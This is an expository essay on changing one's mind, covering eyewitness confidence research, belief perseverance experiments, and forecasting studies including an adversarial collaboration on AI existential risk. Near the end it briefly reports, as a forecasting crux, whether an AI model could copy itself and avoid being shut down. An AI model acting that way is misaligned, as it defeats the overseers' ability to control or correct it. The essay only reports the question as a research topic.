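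Wixted and Mickes give two replies. First, when the researchers gave people only the witness's description of the robber, those people picked the suspect about as often as chance would predict. Second, when Wixted and Mickes changed the model to allow for bias, it fitted the Houston data no better. The first reply helps, although a lineup in which everyone fits the description can still contain an innocent man who looks unusually like the culprit. The second is weaker than it seems, because Wixted and Mickes showed that the revised model could detect bias in simulated sets of 100,000 lineups or more, but the Houston data covered only 348.

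### The case for caution

Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, agree that low confidence at the first identification is a warning and that high confidence can be informative. But they object to treating confidence as more important than everything else in a case. They also think some psychologists have misused the evidence from wrongful convictions.

DNA tests have cleared many people whom eyewitnesses had identified with great confidence at trial. Some psychologists have argued that these witnesses were unsure when they first made the identification. Wixted told a jury in 2019 that in all 91 such cases with records of the first identification, the witness had made it clear she wasn't confident.

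Garrett studied the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States. Mistaken identifications played a part in 190 of the convictions, and he obtained trial records for 161 of those. In 91 of the 161, the records showed that a witness had been uncertain at first, had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, or had said she never saw the culprit's face. The uncertainty came from the witness's own testimony in 34 cases. The other 70 records showed none of these problems, but that doesn't tell us how confident those witnesses were at first. Police recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases, and the 34 admissions of doubt depend on what witnesses remembered by the time of the trial.

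Berkowitz and colleagues are right that these records can't show that confident mistakes at a first lineup are rare, but the records can't show that such mistakes are common either. Every witness in the sample was wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often confident witnesses are right.

A second objection is that a witness's memory may go wrong before she sees a lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for punching a tourist. The clerk decides this is his attacker and tells the police. They put the man in a lineup, and the clerk confidently picks him. However carefully the police run that lineup, they can't learn from it whether the clerk remembers the man from the shop or from the newspaper. Something similar may happen fairly often. In 321 of 703 exonerations that involved mistaken witnesses,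 the innocent person had first become a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory.

Some confident witnesses make more mistakes than others. In one study, people who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they pick the wrong person, and confidence appears to be less informative in witnesses over 40. Slow identifications are less reliable than quick ones.

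Critics have also questioned whether witnesses lower their confidence enough when they had a poor view. Lockamyeir and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who had seen the culprit from 20 metres were right only 63% of the time when they confidently picked the suspect. Wixted and Mickes reply that hardly anyone at that distance was confident: only 19 of 1,194 participants made such an identification, so a few careless people could have distorted the result.

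Some researchers think witnesses usually know when they have had a bad view, and need a face to match their memory more closely before they say they are sure. The experiment by Ayala and colleagues mostly supports this. A third of participants confidently identified a suspect after seeing the culprit from 10 feet, but fewer than 3% did so from 210 feet. Even at 210 feet, the confident participants were right 89% of the time, though there were only 33 of them. This is good evidence that witnesses adjust for a poor view. But a jury that hears a confident identification made after a poor view needs to know how often such identifications are wrong, and there are too few cases to tell.

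Confidence can also be a less reliable guide when witnesses are young or saw the culprit only briefly. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, used virtual-reality headsets to show 842 children and 213 adults a minor theft in which the culprits were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. High confidence didn't predict accuracy, even with the longer exposure. But memory was weak in both conditions, and so few adults made a confident identification that the researchers couldn't plot the adults' results. The findings are therefore mainly evidence against trusting confident children, and we can learn little from them about confident adults.

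An earlier study had given children a good view and found much better results. When they confidently picked a suspect, children were right 87% of the time at ages 4 to 6, 91% at ages 7 to 9, and 97% at ages 10 to 17. The researchers called all three figures high. Moore and colleagues count the first two as failures, because they take Wixted and Wells's phrase "remarkably accurate" to mean at least 95%. So part of this dispute is about how accurate a witness must be before a court should trust her.

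The two sides now agree on more than their arguments suggest. *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025) sets out what Wixted and Mickes agree on with Fitzgerald, who had questioned the Houston lineups, and three other researchers. The six researchers say the link between confidence and accuracy varies predictably with how the police chose the suspect, how they designed and ran the lineup, and when they asked about confidence. They believe an identification can be strong evidence of guilt under some conditions, though they don't regard all of their claims as firmly established. In their own 2025 paper, Wixted and Mickes also reject the slogan "confidence trumps all" and accept that a confident identification may be worthless if something has already contaminated the witness's memory. They still disagree with Moore's group about how poor the witness's view has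 to be before confidence stops being a good guide.

### How feedback inflates confidence

In 1984, Jennifer Thompson looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that confirmed her choice. By his trial in 1985 she was confident that he had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, she wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she picked out his photograph.

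In some experiments, researchers let people pick the wrong person from a lineup and then tell some of them something like "Good, you identified the suspect." They then ask everyone how confident they were when they made the choice. In a 2014 review of these studies, Steblay, Wells and Douglass found that such comments raised confidence by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, a typical witness who heard the comment would be more confident than about 84% of those who heard none.

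Confirming feedback raises confidence less in witnesses who picked the right person than in those who picked the wrong one. This narrows the gap in confidence between the two groups, which makes it harder to tell them apart by their confidence, and relabelling the confidence levels can't repair that.

Witnesses can't correct for the effect of feedback by thinking back, because feedback also changes what they remember about their earlier confidence. They even report having had a better view and paid closer attention. Most people in one experiment denied that the feedback had influenced them, but Wixted and Wells note that it had influenced them as much as it had influenced those who admitted it. Someone who wants to use her original confidence to settle a disagreement may therefore no longer know how sure she was before other people told her she was right.

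An officer can also inflate a witness's confidence without saying anything. Garrioch and Brimacombe gave people a script for running a lineup and led some of them to believe that a particular person was the culprit. Witnesses who picked that person became much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation. Videotapes showed differences in the administrators' behaviour after the choice. All the administrators believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

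The best time to ask a witness how confident she feels is just after she has chosen from the lineup, before anyone has reacted. Asking before the lineup is less useful. Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek (2018), in *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy*, showed people a series of faces and asked how likely they were to recognise each one later. These predictions were a worse guide to accuracy than the confidence people stated after trying to recognise the faces.

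### Blind lineups and the courts

Police can prevent this kind of feedback by assigning the lineup to an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. He can't hint at whom to choose or look pleased afterwards. He should also write down the witness's confidence at once, and many researchers want the police to film the whole procedure. A small police force that can't spare a second officer can put the photographs in shuffled envelopes, so the investigator doesn't know which photo the witness is looking at.

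Blind procedures also protect evidence that favours the suspect. A witness who picks a filler gives the police some reason to think their suspect is innocent. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, people who knew which person was the suspect often failed to record filler choices, while people who didn't know recorded them all.

If a court has a record of how confident the witness was at first, it doesn't need to rely on how sure she sounds months later. In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the US Supreme Court told courts to consider the witness's certainty at the time of the identification. But judges still routinely let witnesses say at trial how sure they are. Such testimony can be very persuasive. In *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (2011), 37.1% of the Americans surveyed thought that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict someone.

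New Jersey tried to make jurors more sceptical of eyewitness confidence. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), a special master reviewed the research for the state's Supreme Court and reported that "confidence is not closely correlated to accuracy". The state then began instructing jurors that eyewitness confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

Wixted and Wells object that the instructions don't distinguish confidence at a well-run first lineup from confidence at trial. The warning about confidence is sound when a witness has had months of encouragement. But a juror who ignores confidence altogether will also ignore a witness's early doubts, which may be the best evidence that the defendant is innocent. In Cotton's case, the jury should have given more weight to Thompson's first words than to her later certainty. Massachusetts follows the research more closely by telling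 jurors to be especially careful if a witness didn't express the same certainty when she first made the identification.

New Jersey also requires blind lineups, by order of its attorney general. Its jurors hear a general warning against trusting a witness's confidence, even though the state has adopted one of the main practices that make confidence trustworthy.

Elsewhere in the United States, practice has changed unevenly. In 2001, no American jurisdiction used blind lineups. By 2017, eight states required them by law, and several others had adopted them by other means. In a 2013 national survey that Nguyen and colleagues cite, police agencies reported using non-blind procedures for 60% of photo lineups and 92.1% of live ones.

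Police now record witnesses' confidence more often. In a newer national survey, reported in *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement* (Amendola, 2026), 84% of agencies said they collected confidence statements for photo lineups, and 72% said they did so for showups, in which the police present a single suspect to the witness soon after the crime. More than half of the agencies didn't know that a witness's initial confidence strongly predicts her accuracy. A prompt statement is also a much weaker safeguard if the officer who writes it down knows which photograph shows the suspect.

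## Why do people keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited?

Many people keep at least part of a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call **belief perseverance**. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this by giving people false information, letting them form a belief, and then admitting that the information was made up. In the same way, a witness who grew surer after an officer praised her choice might keep some of that extra confidence even after learning that the officer had no idea whether she was right.

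### The suicide notes

In an early study, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, describing the task as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. Afterwards they told each student that she had done better than average, worse than average or about average. They had assigned these results at random in advance, so the feedback did not reflect anyone's ability.

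The researchers then explained this to some of the students, who understood and accepted it. But when those students rated their own ability and predicted how well they would do in future, the ones who had supposedly succeeded still gave higher answers than the ones who had supposedly failed.

Vanity can't explain this, because students who were told they had failed kept an undeservedly low opinion of themselves. In the second experiment, students who watched someone else do the task and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of that person. Ross and colleagues tested only girls and young women, 60 at high school and 144 at university. Lepper, Ross and others later found similar effects with false impressions of people's persuasiveness and logical reasoning. More recently, Miketta found in a dissertation that debriefing failed to undo the effects of false negative feedback,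 which lasted a day or longer.

### Risk-taking and firefighters

People may have special reasons to cling to beliefs about themselves, so Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a question that few students care about, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. They also kept the evidence weak. Students read about just two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, and saw each man's answers to five questions that offered a risky and a cautious option. Some students read that the successful man preferred risk, and others read that he preferred caution.

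In the first experiment, which had 70 participants, everyone who read the cases wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two thirds of them then read in a debriefing that the researchers had invented the information, that other students had received the opposite version, and that the researchers didn't know the true relationship. A control group of ten never learned which firefighter had succeeded. In the second experiment, 60 students read the cases, and only some of them wrote an explanation.

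Everyone then anonymously estimated what percentage of a successful firefighter's choices would be risky, and did the same for an unsuccessful one. The table gives the first estimate minus the second, so a positive number means the students thought risk-takers did better.

| | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
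| Explained, no debriefing | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Explained, then debriefing | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No explanation, no debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Explained, then debriefing | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| No explanation, then debriefing | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Anderson and colleagues wrote that the beliefs in the first experiment survived "virtually intact", which overstates their result. On one measure, the gap between the two groups was a little over half as wide with debriefing as without it, and on the other two it was about 70% as wide. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten students in each group that had no debriefing, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the second experiment, debriefing significantly weakened the students' beliefs.

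The debriefed students who had read about a successful cautious man also scored close to zero on this measure, meaning they hardly believed that caution helped. But they stayed far below the control group's average of 25.5, which is a sign of perseverance. Half is still a large share of a belief to keep when it came from two fictitious cases.

When the researchers questioned the students after the debriefing, all of them could describe it accurately and none suspected another trick, but they thought the invented cases happened to match the truth. One student warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody would ever believe that cautious people made better firefighters, even though students with the other booklet had just been explaining why this was true.

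### Explanations without data

Anderson and colleagues think people keep such beliefs because they have already explained to themselves why they would be true. Students who read about the successful risk-taker often imagined him braving a fire to save people while his timid colleague stood by. Those who read that the cautious man succeeded imagined him weighing the dangers while a reckless colleague rushed in and endangered everybody. Either story makes sense without the case studies. A student who learned that the cases were fictitious still had her story, and it still made the relationship between risk-taking and success seem likely. A scientist who has worked out why early humans would have settled in some region may likewise still believe they did after the fossils turn out to be worthless.

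The second experiment tested this idea. Among students who had written an explanation, the gap after a debriefing was about two thirds as wide as it was without one. Among those who had written nothing, it was about half as wide. Writing an explanation made a significant difference on the three measures combined, but not on this one alone. Nearly all of the difference on this measure came from students who had read about the successful cautious man.

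What the students wrote also seemed to matter. In the first experiment, those who gave a general reason kept more of their belief than those who merely restated how the two men differed. In the second, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* proposes that a belief depends on which causal arguments come to mind most readily. If so, people may keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited because they can easily think of arguments for it and have never tried to think of any against it.

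### When corrections work

Psychologists who study misinformation have found a similar pattern, the **continued influence effect**. In a 1994 study by Johnson and Seifert, people who read a text containing a false claim that the text later retracted were more likely to rely on that claim when they drew conclusions than people who read the text without it. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) cites research that found the same problem in jurors, whose verdicts were still affected by evidence after they were told that it was inadmissible and that they should disregard it.

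Greenspan and Loftus showed people a video of a theft and then misled some of them with leading questions. One question mentioned a woman's red jacket, which was really grey, and another implied that the thief took a camera, when he had actually taken a wallet. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some people still gave the false details. In a second experiment, with 439 participants, they tried a fuller debriefing that explained how memory errors occur. It eliminated the effect of the misleading questions when it also named the false details.

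Other corrections have worked well too. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), researchers persuaded 52% of participants that something had happened to them when it hadn't. Only 6.8% believed it right after the debriefing, and 8% three days later. *Debriefing works* (2023) reports that people found fake news stories less believable a week after a detailed debriefing, although some still "remembered" events they no longer believed had happened. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (2015), people who learned that an accused researcher was innocent ended up with about as good an opinion of him as the control group had.

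These corrections may have worked better because they told people that the event never happened, or that the researcher was innocent. The students in the older experiments learned only that their evidence was worthless. They could accept the debriefing and still think that they were good judges of suicide notes, or that risk-takers made good firefighters. This can't be the whole explanation, though. In a 2009 study by Otgaar and colleagues, nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory after a debriefing, and the false events included abduction by a UFO.

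If the explanation is even partly right, people may also keep mistaken beliefs after learning that a peer disagrees. A peer's dissent gives someone a reason to think she has made a mistake, but it usually doesn't show her what the mistake was. Research on overconfidence is even less specific, because it isn't about any particular belief. In this respect, both resemble the debriefings that left people's beliefs partly intact.

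Discredited evidence differs from conflicting evidence, which people can sometimes reasonably leave unresolved. Classic studies suggested that people who read research contradicting their views keep those views or even strengthen them. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *conflicting evidence* (2025) describes work by Anglin, a psychologist, that challenges this claim. She also doubts that two studies with opposite findings should change anyone's mind. The firefighter students can't justify keeping their belief this way, because their two cases were both worthless as evidence.

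### Explaining the opposite

Ross and colleagues found that a different debriefing usually removed the students' mistaken impressions of themselves. They told the students that the results were random and also explained perseverance, so the students knew that their first impression might linger. In 2007, McFarland and colleagues had more success than usual by explaining how researchers produce false feedback.

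Even a good debriefing may not remove the feelings that a deception caused. Miketta had people play a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players seemed to exclude them. The supposedly most effective kind of debriefing did not improve their mood, and the ill effects lasted several hours. But this doesn't show that they still believed they had been rejected, because someone can feel hurt while knowing that nobody rejected her.

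Another remedy, based on the idea that explanations keep beliefs going, is to have people explain why the opposite might be true. Anderson and colleagues noticed that their debriefing gave students no reason to consider why the opposite relationship might hold. They suggested asking people to explain the opposite after the debriefing, or to list possible reasons for both relationships before seeing any evidence. Anderson later took up both ideas in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) reports that several studies have found people hold on less to a discredited belief if they write a causal explanation for an alternative claim. Practitioners use a more general form of the exercise with overconfident experts.

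Ross and others showed in 1977 that explaining a possible event in someone's life makes it seem more likely, even when nobody has claimed that it happened. So explaining the opposite of a belief could make a person doubt it even if she has good evidence for it. The exercise is safest for someone who has just learned that her evidence was bad.

### Must she give the belief up?

Anderson and colleagues assume that someone who accepts that all the evidence behind her belief is worthless should return to what she believed before. The philosopher Gilbert Harman makes this less obvious in *Change in View* (1986), where he attacks what he calls the foundations theory, the view that people must keep track of their original reasons and drop any belief without an adequate one. According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman objects that people usually can't remember their original reasons, and shouldn't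 try to because that would clutter their minds. They would therefore have to give up most of their beliefs if they followed the theory. Harman proposes that a person should abandon a belief only when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good.

Under this rule, whether the firefighter students may keep their belief depends on what they take their reasons to be. A student who thinks she believes it because of the two cases now knows that her reasons are no good, so she has to drop the belief. If she instead thinks she believes it because a timid firefighter would let people die, she doesn't think her reasons are bad and may keep it. Harman therefore agrees with his critics about anyone who knows that her belief rests entirely on a falsehood. He is more lenient towards people who have lost track of where a belief came from, which can easily happen when they invent an explanation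 for it.

Feldman replies that people often gain a new justification after losing the old one. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him lately. So a theory can require a current justification for every belief without requiring people to give up most of their beliefs. When someone has neither the old justification nor a new one, Feldman thinks her belief is unjustified. His example is someone who believes that it will be sunny next Sunday, the day of a family picnic, but has no forecast or other reason to think so.

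The debriefed students are more like the hopeful picnicker than like Feldman on Cuomo. They can't appeal to a good record on such questions, because they know how they formed this belief. They might say their explanation is itself a new justification. Anderson and colleagues accept that this is sometimes true, since even an invented case can lead someone to notice a real cause or recall real evidence that she had underrated. But they point out that the two booklets moved students in opposite directions, so at least one group must have moved away from the truth. A student who knows this should suspect that she finds her explanation convincing mainly because of the booklet she happened to get.

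Suppose two debriefed students, one from each group, argue about firefighters. Neither mentions the case studies, which they both know are fictitious. Each gives her explanation and finds the other's weaker. Each feels that she has good reasons and has thought the matter through, so each may conclude that Kelly's norm allows her to stand firm. Kelly could rightly answer that his norm is about scrutinising evidence, and that these two have none. But neither student can discover this by examining how well supported she feels, because a reason she made up to fit false evidence seems to her like any other reason.

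These two students would do better to split the difference. If each held the average view of her group in the first experiment, they would meet at about 17 points. That is closer than either's starting view to the control group's 25.5, which is roughly what they would have thought without the booklets. But compromise helps them only because the researchers misled them in opposite directions. Two students with the same booklet would probably have agreed, so no disagreement would have prompted either to reconsider.

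## How far do the best forecasters move when they learn something new?

Unlike the students with views about firefighters, forecasters usually find out who was right, so researchers can check whether people who revise their beliefs get closer to the truth than people who hold on to them.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, says this made it unclear what anyone meant by an "expert". Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As a group, the forecasters did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explained most things by one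 big idea, did worse than his "foxes", who drew on many ideas.

Tetlock also asked some of the experts in advance how much a particular outcome would change their minds. When their predictions turned out wrong, they usually changed their minds less than they had said they would. They had set that standard themselves, so they couldn't complain that it was unfair.

### Superforecasters

Tetlock and his colleagues later formed the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The tournament ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as a president losing office by a certain date, and could revise them until the question closed. At the end of each season, the most accurate 2% became **superforecasters** and joined small teams of other superforecasters.

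The top 2% of forecasters will include some who were merely lucky, but luck can't explain most of the differences in accuracy. When researchers split each person's questions into two random halves, accuracy on one half correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other.

Superforecasters were better calibrated than other forecasters and better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could make that distinction as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some of that advantage may have come from their training and teammates rather than talent.

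### Frequent, small revisions

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used the tournament to study how good forecasters change their minds. They analysed 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months. Participants did not see anyone else's forecasts, so the study concerns how people respond to news rather than to peers.

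The researchers measured how often forecasters updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they reaffirmed a forecast. Suppose a forecaster enters 25%, then 25% again, then 45%, then 9%. Her frequency is three, because the researchers counted the first forecast and both changes but not the repeat. Her average revision is 28 points, the average of 20 and 36. Her reaffirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries was a reaffirmation. The researchers did not count leaving an old forecast in place as reaffirming it.

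The average forecaster made only two forecasts per question and moved 20 points at a time. Atanasov and colleagues tested whether these habits predicted accuracy by measuring the habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. They repeated this with 50 different splits.

The table gives the Brier scores their model predicted for an untrained forecaster who was average in every other respect. The average score was 0.36. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so its values are twice those used elsewhere in this discussion.

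| Habit | Low (one standard deviation below average) | High (one above) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1: score 0.39 | 2.8: score 0.33 |
| Average revision | 10 points: score 0.33 | 31 points: score 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that were reaffirmations | 1%: score 0.35 | 37%: score 0.37 |

The best forecasters changed their minds often but not by much. Reaffirming a forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy, but this is little evidence against standing firm, because the link was weak and no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

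People who made small, frequent revisions were also the best calibrated. On a yes-or-no question, their calibration error corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 points between the stated probability and how often the event occurred, compared with about 11 points for people who made large, infrequent revisions. Superforecasters took the same approach further, averaging 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per revision.

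### Do small steps make people accurate?

People who revised in small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. The correlation between small revisions and accuracy is therefore not a reason to make smaller revisions. Frequent revisers, however, started out no more accurate than anyone else and improved as they went along.

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated each person's last forecast as if every revision had been up to 30% larger or smaller. Shrinking the revisions made the scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores by an average of 0.3%, and even the people who took small steps would have gained a little. If taking small steps made forecasts accurate, shrinking everyone's revisions should have improved the scores.

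The best evidence for a causal effect comes from training. The project randomly assigned forecasters to conditions that tested training, teamwork and the tracking of top performers (Mellers et al., 2014). The training took about an hour and taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combine several sources, and update on new information. It improved accuracy by about 8–10%. Trained forecasters' revisions were also 12% smaller than other forecasters', although Atanasov and some of his co-authors explained in *Scientific American* that nobody had told the trainees to take smaller steps.

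The researchers estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the benefit of training. However, they had randomised the training but not the size of the revisions. Someone who learns to start from base rates will make a better first forecast and then have less reason to move far from it, so the smaller revisions could be a by-product of that better forecast.

### Three forecasters and one event

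Suppose three people forecast the same event once a week for four weeks. The table gives each person's average Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, both if the event occurs and if it doesn't.

| | Weekly forecasts | Score if it occurs | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella | 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Victor | 90%, 20%, 90%, 20% | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| Grace | 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% | 0.169 | 0.419 |

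The event occurs, so Grace does best and Stella does worst. But this doesn't show that Stella was wrong to stay at 30%. Events that deserve a 30% forecast happen three times in ten, and this may have been one of them. If the event hadn't happened, Stella would have had by far the best score, and each of Grace's updates would have made her forecast less accurate. Only a long series of questions can show which of them forecasts better.

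Victor has less of an excuse, because he would have done better by saying 50% every week, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. He would also have done better by saying 55%, the average of his four forecasts, every week. That scores about 0.20 if the event occurs and 0.30 if it doesn't. Compared with that steady forecast, his swings worsened his score by the same amount in either case.

Large changes are right when the news is strong enough. By Bayes' rule, Victor's drop from 90% to 20% requires evidence that is 36 times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. To go back up a week later, he needs equally strong evidence in the other direction. Each of Grace's steps requires evidence only about twice as likely under one outcome as under the other. But if the president had resigned in the second week, Grace should have moved almost to 100% at once, and moving up by only 15 points would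 have been a serious mistake. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to clinical drug trials or professional sport, where a single result can remove much of the uncertainty.

### A test for moving too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test for excessive movement that doesn't require knowing what news people received. The test relies on the fact that someone who follows Bayes' rule must, on average, become more certain as she changes her mind. If her beliefs keep moving a long way but she never becomes more certain, that suggests she is changing them too much.

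One measure of movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty can be measured by p × (1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, total movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

A rational person can't expect her next forecast to be higher or lower, on average, than her current one. If she did, she should already have changed it. Because her average forecast stays the same, each revision raises the square of her forecast, on average, by the square of the revision. Her uncertainty is p minus p squared, where p is the probability she forecasts, so it falls on average by the same amount.

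Stella's 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21. If she stays there until the answer is known, she then moves either up 70 points, which counts as 0.49, or down 30 points, which counts as 0.09. If 30% was the right forecast, the first happens 30% of the time and the second 70%, so her average movement is 0.147 + 0.063, or 0.21.

Victor started at 90%, with an uncertainty of 0.09. By the time the event occurred, his movement had reached 2.11. One question usually can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because the rule holds only on average. But movement can't be negative, so a rational forecaster whose movement averages 0.09 can reach 2.11 on at most about 4% of such questions. If Victor often forecasts like this, he is overreacting.

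Grace passes easily on this question, because her total movement was 0.09 against an initial uncertainty of 0.24. But small steps are a good sign only when nobody could have predicted their direction. If her forecasts rise by 15 points week after week on most questions, she can predict the next rise and should make it now.

When Atanasov and colleagues applied the test, people who made small revisions exceeded the Bayesian standard by only 0.006 on average, while people who made large ones exceeded it by 0.074. Too much movement can come from an overconfident starting forecast as well as from overreaction to news, so this result may not conflict with the earlier finding that most forecasters would have gained slightly from larger revisions. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% on events that really have a 20% chance, and stays there until the outcomes are known. Her movement will average about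 0.18, nearly four times what her initial uncertainty of 0.05 allows, even though she never reacted to any news.

Careless answers can also fail the test that compares how much beliefs move with how much surer people become, because random reporting errors count as movement. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied this test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations. Beliefs moved about five times as much as they should have, given how much surer people became. The paper's simulations suggested that reporting errors alone were unlikely to explain such a large gap.

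### An argument that changed few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Experts on AI thought human extinction from AI was much more likely than superforecasters did, and neither side persuaded the other much. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an **adversarial collaboration**, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

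The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

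The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Even that drop was only partly due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Splitting the difference would have required far more movement, to about 12.5%, the average of 0.10% and 25%. If each side had changed its odds by the same factor, they would have met at about 1.8%. The concerned group would have had to divide its odds by 18, and the sceptics would have had to multiply theirs by 18 rather than the 1.2 they did.

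Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also didn't disagree mainly about the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by about 2030 and would change their views the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

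The groups differed more over how to reason about such questions. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Much of their dispute was about how soon things might go wrong. When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar answers, with medians of 30% and 40%.

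Each group said it would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds about AI risk. Someone who would follow her allies but not her opponents is partly using agreement with her to decide whose judgment counts, which conciliationists forbid. She might have a better reason, though. For example, she may know that her allies are hard to persuade, so only important news would move them.

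Participants in other adversarial collaborations have reported more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and about 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theories. But most of them could run an experiment together and look at the result, which isn't possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

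### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament settled so far. But on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

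These four mistakes are closer to one mistake than four, since they all come from underestimating the same technology. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't just slow to expect change. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey about a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved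 three between them.

A later survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI would affect society by 2040. People answered on a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89, which is roughly where the experts had started, and the gap between the groups halved. Three quarters of participants stayed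 within one level of their earlier forecast.

These were different people answering a different question, so the comparison with the adversarial collaboration is loose. Still, it fits what the sceptics said there, that demonstrations would move them more than arguments would.

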